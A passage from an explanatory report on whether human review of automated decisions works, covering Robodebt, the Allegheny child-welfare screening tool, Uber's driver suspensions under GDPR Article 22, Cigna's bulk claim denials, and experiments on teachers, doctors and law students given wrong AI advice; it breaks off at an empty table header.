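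Australia made the same mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme. From 2016, its welfare agency compared people's annual income in tax office records with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If someone did not explain a difference, the software could spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 from July to December and claimed benefits from January to June would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the tax year. Compliance officers had previously asked employers for payroll records in such cases, but under Robodebt recipients had to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the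 scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

### Wrong risk scores at the Allegheny hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the Allegheny County hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of items from public records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The records cover earlier contact with child services, criminal justice, public welfare and behavioural health. One statistical model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. Workers see the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

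After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries behind the tool were wrongly returning zeros, so earlier contact with child services, for example, could count as none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others too high. The county's disclosure of the fault gave researchers an unusual opportunity to study how workers respond to false scores, since deliberately showing them such scores in real abuse cases would be unethical.

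De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score workers had seen with the score the tool should have displayed. They used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, after excluding those on which workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate.

Workers paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but its selection changed. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

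But workers did not always follow the mandatory label. When the screen displayed it, they investigated 66% of the calls and dropped the rest, even though dropping a call required a supervisor's approval. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57%. The lower rate suggests that workers could recognize some of the false labels, but they still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly flagged.

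Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. After investigators visited, the county opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores and 15% of the others in that range, which supports the workers' choices. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

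Overstated scores made little visible difference to workers' decisions outside the highest range. The study doesn't explain the contrast. Workers may have been more afraid of missing an abused child than of sending an unnecessary investigator. It may also be easier to notice a worrying entry in a family's records than to conclude from the lack of one that a high score is wrong.

### What the call workers knew

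The call workers knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family in the county's data system, which held the correct entries even when the tool received zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they were used to interpreting the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who joined later would do as well.

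The tool did not show the reasons for its scores. If it had listed the facts behind each score, workers might have spotted the false zeros. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, making the errors harder to catch.

Pennsylvania's hotline workers still disagreed with the screening tool, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In Michigan, a consulting firm had proposed a similar rule requiring examiners to get a manager's approval to reject MiDAS's recommendation. The agency instead let the computer issue findings by itself. Under the proposal, a person would at least have reviewed each case, but an examiner who could see only averaged wages would have had little evidence to justify a rejection to the manager.

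The Allegheny results do not show that workers recognised wrong scores as wrong. A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would also have "corrected" many of them. The errors were also not assigned at random, so calls with wrong scores may have differed from other calls in ways that affected the decision.

The recalculated score, which is the estimate the tool was meant to produce, can also be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. Some of its inputs changed as cases developed, for instance when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations tended to add worrying facts, the families whom workers chose to investigate would end up with higher recalculated scores, and the workers would look better at judging risk than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros, but their main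 comparisons include both.

### Later evidence

Researchers have since tried to determine whether Allegheny's workers improve on the tool overall. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the workers' decisions with a rule of investigating every child with a high score and no others. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9.

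Their results on accuracy were much less stable. In their first analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, partly because a variable that identified individual children contained errors. With the data the county supplied, the workers were right more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also had to measure accuracy by whether children were removed from home, which is an imperfect test because a removal normally follows an investigation and so depends partly on the decision under study.

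Better evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams had access to a risk score for a randomly selected group of families, and consulted it in at least 73% of decisions about them. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other group, although the county investigated about the same share of families in both.

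By design, the workers in this trial had more information than the tool. They could see the child welfare records it relied on, as well as the current allegation and other sources, such as criminal records. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it saved them some of the work of searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new report and on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They had to infer this from the data because letting the tool decide by itself was neither legal nor practical.

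Extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides, however. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied also had it, and still overrode their algorithm badly. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with the tool, they said it gave too much weight to the past and didn't account for context. That objection applies to good and bad scores alike, so caseworkers can't use it to decide which to reject. An Allegheny worker who found an earlier removal in the records, when the tool had counted none, had a reason to distrust that particular score.

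## Uber's driver suspensions and what the law counts as human review

In Michigan, employees who worked on fraud files mostly applied the computer's rules to the computer's data. A European court may treat such a decision as fully automated, even though people took part. The ride-hailing company Uber has fought two cases over this in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters. In 2023, judges decided that Uber's reviewers had contributed almost nothing to some decisions. In 2026, the Dutch regulator found that other decisions had involved no reviewers and fined Uber €824,990,000.

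### From a French complaint to an Amsterdam court

The case that led to the fine began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, which left them unable to earn money through the app. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority led the investigation because Uber has a headquarters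 in the Netherlands.

While that complaint was pending, four other drivers went to court in Amsterdam. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Uber argued that people had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then examined the case under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that both had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021, the district court accepted this description and ruled that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

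On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that the review had not been "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions or what qualified them, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the three drivers for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

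The fourth driver had attended an interview before Uber closed the account. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

Both courts heard about the same procedure, but the district court accepted a description of how review was supposed to work, while the Court of Appeal looked for signs that it had worked in these particular cases. An interview is a modest but sensible sign, because a driver may be the only person who knows that the police had closed the direct road, just as Michigan's claimants were often the only people who could say which weeks they had worked. An interview doesn't show that the interviewer reached the right answer. The Court of Appeal examined how Uber had made its decisions, not whether the drivers had cheated.

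Requiring two people to agree can be a strong safeguard. If each reviewer independently recognises 60% of false accusations, both will miss only 16%, so together they catch 84%. But two colleagues who read the same software report under the same protocol will tend to miss the same cases. If they always do, the catch rate stays at 60%.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes" and said the ruling concerned only a few British drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*.

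The three drivers also won a right to an explanation, so Uber had to disclose which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each carried. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks, but the court considered a complete refusal disproportionate. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber still had not complied in two drivers' cases. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*). The union says Uber had sent more details of its human review but nothing meaningful about the software's profiling.

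The court did not grant the interviewed driver an explanation because it read the right to one as applying only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch law-journal note, objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and points out that the Austrian regulator has read the same provision more broadly. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer owes the driver less information about its software, even if the reviewer relied heavily on it.

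### The fine and Uber's defence

The Dutch regulator decided the French complaint on 17 August 2026, and the news came out four days later. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the regulator considered Uber's temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and its temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings, to be automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about how it made these decisions. It set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which helps explain how a complaint from 171 people led to the second-largest fine ever issued under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

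Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision as of October. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the regulator examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". According to Sterling, Uber also says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed these accounts before any permanent closure. Uber contradicts the regulator on low ratings, saying it never automated permanent closures. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it closed only 126 accounts in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

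The appeal may settle who is right about the permanent closures. The figure of 126 is less helpful than it sounds, because it covers a single year and leaves out drivers whom the software blocked temporarily on suspicion of fraud. Uber's point about brief suspensions is stronger, since losing an afternoon of work is much less serious than losing an account. But a reviewer who sees the case after the block cannot give the driver those hours back. If the regulator's findings are right, no person reviewed the temporary blocks before they took effect, and mistakes could only be corrected later.

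### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Both Uber cases depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union described this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

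The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

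Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a human was sufficiently involved before it was made. If a decision is automated and an exception allows it, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene afterwards. Uber's defence in the 2023 case relied on human involvement beforehand.

Article 22 does not specify how much human involvement is enough. EU regulators addressed this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes passages of the guidelines that warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement". Under these passages, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision,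 and must consider all the relevant data.

A company can also use software to assess a person and leave the final decision to another firm. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends this score to banks. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

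The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

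The judgment makes it much harder for an organisation to rely on a person who merely passes a score along. The Court did not specify how closely a bank must follow a score to be drawing "strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low. That finding is evidence of what people do with a score but, like the evidence that Spanish police officers nearly always followed VioGén, it does not show how carefully they look at the file.

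An organisation could override more scores to look independent, but this might make its decisions worse. Suppose a score leads to the wrong decision for 50 of 1,000 applicants, and staff reverse 100 of the 1,000 decisions at random to show that they are not drawing strongly on the score. On average, they correct five errors and introduce 95, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 140.

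### The British rules and a study of recruiters

In Britain, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, while the original remains in force in the EU, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* explains. British organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, are still more tightly restricted. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, which brought the 2023 case for the drivers, had warned that the government's plans would strip workers of the protections they had just won in Amsterdam.

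The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and Article 22D lets the government make regulations about what qualifies. The regulator's criteria are in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which it published as draft guidance on 31 March. The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence that outcome,
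- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, since it happens long before the system makes a decision about anyone. A person has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, so a review that started after Uber had blocked the account would not count.

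The draft also says that a system does not make a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. It is unclear whether this would cover Michigan's MiDAS. The state agency had written the system's rules, but it used them to conclude that people had committed fraud, which is very different from rejecting a payment card.

Employers seem to find these criteria difficult to apply to themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on the regulator's discussions with employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence suggested that in practice many were letting the tools decide. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green and gave the manager access to everyone's answers. The manager had been trained to review all the scores,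 but concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and rejected the red ones after a glance.

The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. Green candidates in the same process may get a proper review. But the good applicants the tool misjudged are among the reds, so the manager will catch almost none of these mistakes, however carefully they read the green files.

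An employer can fix this by reviewing every candidate properly, which takes the decisions outside the special rules, or by admitting that the decisions are automated and providing the safeguards. These options protect different people. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period led to an appeal. If wrongly rejected candidates contested decisions at a similar rate, the right to contest could correct at most 7% of the errors, fewer than reviewers would correct if they caught just 10%. A candidate who is fairly sure the decision is wrong and is willing to contest it may still prefer an explanation and a hearing. The law could require both, but review that counts as meaningful removes the duty to provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

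### The EU AI Act and two American approaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly binds the companies that build high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. They must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems.

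The AI Act can help interpret Article 22, though it does not replace it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on Article 14 of the Act, scientific literature and the few existing court decisions to explain what makes intervention meaningful. One part of Article 14 resembles Uber's two-person rule. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Working separately makes the second person more likely to catch what the first one missed.

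Colorado's SB26-189 presumes that a score influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw the score, so the person affected doesn't have to prove what the decision-maker was thinking. The presumption will also cover some decision-makers who were hardly influenced, as the Allegheny call workers seem to have been when a score was too low. It still seems reasonable, because the organisation has the records that could rebut it and the person affected usually has none.

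California's SB 947, a bill on workplace systems introduced in 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers and require them to verify its output independently. That addresses the weakness in Michigan more directly than a demand for human involvement would, because an investigator who had to find a payslip could have caught the averaging mistake instead of approving it merely by being "involved".

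### Four conditions for effective oversight

Legal criteria accumulate from statutes and disputes, so they do not always fit together. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) instead sets out four conditions a person must meet to be reasonably held responsible for overseeing a system. The person needs enough power to intervene and access to the relevant information about the system and the situation. They also need self-control, meaning the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom can undermine. Finally, they need intentions that fit the role, because a reviewer who only wants to clear the queue may be ineffective even if they meet the other three conditions.

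Much of this is already in the regulators' criteria, though unevenly.

| Condition | ICO draft | AEPD | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Authority to change the decision before it applies | Authority, and a procedure that leaves time to use it | Ability to disregard, reverse or stop |
| Access to information | Training, and the data behind the decision | Training, the system's data, and relevant facts it left out | Understanding of limits and correct reading of output |
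| Self-control | No separate criterion | Enough time and resources, and freedom from pressure | Awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Active involvement, not a "token gesture" | Diligence and independence | No separate criterion |

The Spanish list gives the most practical account of a reviewer's working conditions. It includes pressure from an employer that has invested in the system, limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and penalties for disputing them. It also gives the example of a reviewer who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day. That requires reading about 21 pages a minute, which is impossible whatever the reviewer's authority or training.

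### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna provides an extreme test of these conditions. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica, describes a system called PxDx that compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for it. If a test or procedure is not on the list, a company doctor can sign the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

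Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not involve AI and was used to pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care because of it.

On paper, the doctors met several of the criteria. They were medically qualified, they had the authority to approve a claim, and the denial did not take effect until they signed. They could presumably also have opened the files. But they lacked self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, because nobody can read a medical file and form a judgment about it in 1.2 seconds. Their intentions are harder to assess. A doctor may have wanted to treat patients fairly and trusted the list, or may have wanted to finish the batch.

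Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the system did, but it doesn't make the review adequate. A patient who has already had the test can still end up with a bill. Whether the software uses AI also makes little difference to the doctor's role, since MiDAS did not use it either. Cigna's best defence is that a matching rule might be right nearly every time, in which case careful reading would have caught few errors at great expense. The average of 1.2 seconds doesn't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. But an insurer that trusts its rule that much could call the denials automated and defend the rule's accuracy, instead of having a doctor sign them, which suggests that somebody has considered the patient.

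Appeals would not have revealed the error rate. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal for one of the tests on the list. The other 95% would include people whose claim Cigna had rightly refused, people who were put off by the paperwork, and people who assumed a doctor had reviewed their claim.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green criticizes laws of this kind, drawing on a survey of 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green's first objection is that all of them assume people can judge an algorithm's advice well, which people mostly can't. In experiments, reviewers often fail to notice bad advice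 and often override good advice for bad reasons.

Green's second objection is that the policies then do harm. A government agency can adopt an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone, and answer critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Because that person cannot fix the algorithm's faults, the faults still affect the public, who have a false sense of security. Vendors and senior officials also avoid some hard questions about whether to use the system at all.

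In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, the operator may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish discusses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the attention fell on the operators and pilots. A reviewer with a queue of several hundred cases is in a similar position, because the organisation sets the pace and chooses the software but the reviewer's name goes on the decision.

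### What defenders of review can say

The Uber ruling partly answers both of them. Uber pointed to its reviewers, but the Court of Appeal did not accept that their involvement was enough. It ruled against the company and did not blame the two employees in Kraków. Article 22 places the duty on the organisation, so it is hard to use to shift blame onto staff, at least in court. An employer can still discipline a reviewer internally, and data protection law does little to prevent that.

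Green's claim about human ability is also too strong if it means that review cannot work. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have done better with the tool than it would have done alone. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied are better evidence for Green, although a minority of them beat the algorithm. Most of the legal criteria come close to assuming that any qualified person can review decisions adequately, and this evidence undermines that assumption.

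Human involvement can also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. A driver accused of fraud may want to hear the accusation and answer it, whether or not this changes the result. Green's objection does not apply to this benefit, but it is a reason to keep the benefit separate from claims about safety, because a hearing prevents no errors if the official always agrees with the computer.

Green does not propose removing people from these decisions, but would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then get a say before the agency went ahead. Such evidence would be expensive to gather. A large welfare department could run an experiment with its caseworkers, but a town council with two housing officers could not learn much from one. A sensible compromise might be to require evidence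 only where serious errors are likely, and to let small organisations rely on tests that others have run with similar staff and software.

The timing of the case also supports Green's argument. The French drivers complained in 2020 about suspensions dating back to 2018, and the regulator fined Uber in 2026. A court can punish token human review afterwards, but by then the drivers have gone without the money for years. Evidence collected before launch could have protected them.

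### Whether the law requires a measured catch rate

Article 22, Britain's Articles 22A to 22D and Article 14 of the AI Act do not require an organisation to measure its reviewers' catch rate, and the criteria from the ICO and the Spanish regulator do not include it. Those criteria cover the conditions a reviewer works under, such as authority, training, information and time. All of these probably help, and some are close to essential, but they do not guarantee a high catch rate.

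Article 14 of the AI Act leaves the most room for such a measurement, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could reasonably ask a company to prove this with test results, or could accept a checklist. But the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy, so an organisation may have an accuracy figure for its software but not for the people who check it.

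The Court of Appeal came close to asking for a catch rate, the share of wrong fraud flags that reviewers catch, when it noted the lack of examples and figures from Uber's risk team. Uber could have measured this by adding the files of 100 drivers it knew to be honest to the review queue, marked as suspected fraud. If the reviewers had cleared 60 of them, their catch rate would have been about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points. A second batch of proven fraud cases would have shown how often the reviewers wrongly cleared drivers.

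The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. Such records can expose reviews that could not have caught any errors. ProPublica, for example, found in Cigna's internal records that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. The records would not show how many errors reviewers catch.

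## Teachers, doctors and court reviewers given wrong AI advice

Uber could have tested its fraud reviewers by putting the files of honest drivers in their queue. Researchers run similar experiments, using cases with known answers to see what people do when an AI is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the results, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect AI advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance lowers a reviewer's catch rate, and under-reliance raises the false override rate. Four recent experiments with teachers, doctors, law students, and people who work in hiring and lending found both mistakes, sometimes in the same people.

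### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. The list showed either four correct answers, which made the grade too harsh (it should have been 8), or one, which made it too lenient (it should have been 2). The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

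The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off. When the grade they were given was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague were off by an average of 1.38 points, and those who thought it came from an AI were off by 1.58.

That gap is about 14% larger under the AI label. Goulas and colleagues report 22% because they adjusted for the teachers' age, subject, education and other characteristics, which raises the difference from 0.2 to 0.3 points. They assigned the labels at random, so the unadjusted difference is also a fair estimate, and a range of about 14% to 22% is probably the safest summary.

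When the grade was too lenient, the teachers ended up 1.93 points off if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.81 if it was labeled as an AI's, a difference that chance could easily explain. On its own, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a label effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, an analysis of both groups together found that the AI label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

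The label's effect was small compared with the error that teachers left in place whatever the label. Although they only had to count the correct answers on a list, they removed only about half of the three-point error when the suggested grade was harsh, and less when it was lenient. Some of the remaining error may not be due to deference to the suggested grade. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so it is unclear how far from the "fair" grade these teachers would have been on their own.

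Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a harsh AI as competent, so they hesitate to correct it. In their analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is doubtful. The teachers rated the AI's ability after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. On average, they also rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its competence.

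The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give schools little reason to assume that teachers who are confident with technology will be the best reviewers. General scepticism did not seem to protect the teachers either. They averaged −1 on a scale from −5 to +5 when asked whether they would be willing to let an AI grade.

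### A heart-sound system that stops working

The teachers each saw one mistake. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a system that has been working well begins to fail. Their 48 participants listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still training under supervision, though the paper describes all 48 as physicians.

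The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different heartbeat, as an extra sign that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their mind. Psychologists call the second procedure a **cognitive forcing** technique because it makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer.

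With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, so participants must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing between the two possible answers.

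In the last three blocks, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working alone. The researchers could tell because half of the participants had recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, and they were right more often than the answers participants gave after seeing the AI's.

Few of the 48 realised that the AI had become less reliable. Six mentioned it afterwards, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although by then all its advice was wrong.

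The researchers expected that having to answer before seeing the AI's answer would help, but the results show no sign of this. In the last block, the people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in a block, the study is too small to conclude that forming a view first does harm.

Schlicker and colleagues think the participants may have doubted themselves instead of the AI. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice became less confident in their initial answers, although these were as good as before. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have caused this.

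Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings, the AI is right about 96%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 recordings, they will disagree on 224, and the AI will be right in 192 of those. It is therefore sensible for the doctor to defer to the AI whenever they disagree, since the AI will be right in 86% of those cases. If the AI is right only half the time, they will disagree on 500 recordings and the doctor will be right in 400 of them, so always deferring would be wrong in 80% of disagreements. A doctor who forms an opinion first can compare it with the AI's answer, but the comparison alone doesn't show which answer to keep.

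*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) also reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Experience helps a little against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammogram experiment in which they cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80% to 20%, and of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%.

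The heart-sound experiment was artificial in ways that could have made the AI's failure easier or harder to notice than in practice. The AI went from excellent to useless within 40 recordings, and a slower or patchier failure might be even harder to notice. But participants also couldn't examine a patient, see other test results or ask a colleague. It is also impossible to tell whether the mismatched pictures in the last block made participants more suspicious or just confused them.

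### Law students checking debt cases

The third experiment used an AI's real mistakes instead of planted errors. In the United States, a court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, and such judgments are very common in debt collection. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of the people sued over debts respond, so in most cases only the court's staff might notice a defective claim. They spend about four minutes on each case and have to check more than a dozen requirements.

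In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a language model to recommend whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements. For example, a company that bought the debt must show when the debtor last paid, and must have sued within four years of that date. The assistant quotes the passages that support its recommendation and links to the pages they come from.

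The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students would have the AI assistant. They counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of three research assistants who had examined each case independently.

Students who used the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students and spent 26% less time on each requirement. Each group made 1,428 decisions. The published accuracy rates imply that the unaided students got about 165 wrong, the students with the assistant got about 90 wrong, and the assistant alone would have got about 104 wrong.

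Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though for nearly every requirement they accepted some that unaided students had got right. If they caught at least half of the 104 wrong recommendations, they accepted no more than about 52. In the other 38 or more of their 90 errors, the assistant was right and the student rejected its advice or ran out of time. Under-reliance may have caused nearly as many of their errors as over-reliance, or more.

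Using the assistant removed about 75 of the students' 165 errors, but their review removed only about 14 of the assistant's 104 errors, an improvement too small to be statistically significant. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now far behind the best ones. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes for reviewers to catch.

The overall gain hides important differences because it counts every error equally. The table below separates defects by severity. The numbers are approximate because they were calculated from rounded rates.

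| Defect | Cases with it, out of 204 | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Wrongly rejected without AI | Wrongly rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
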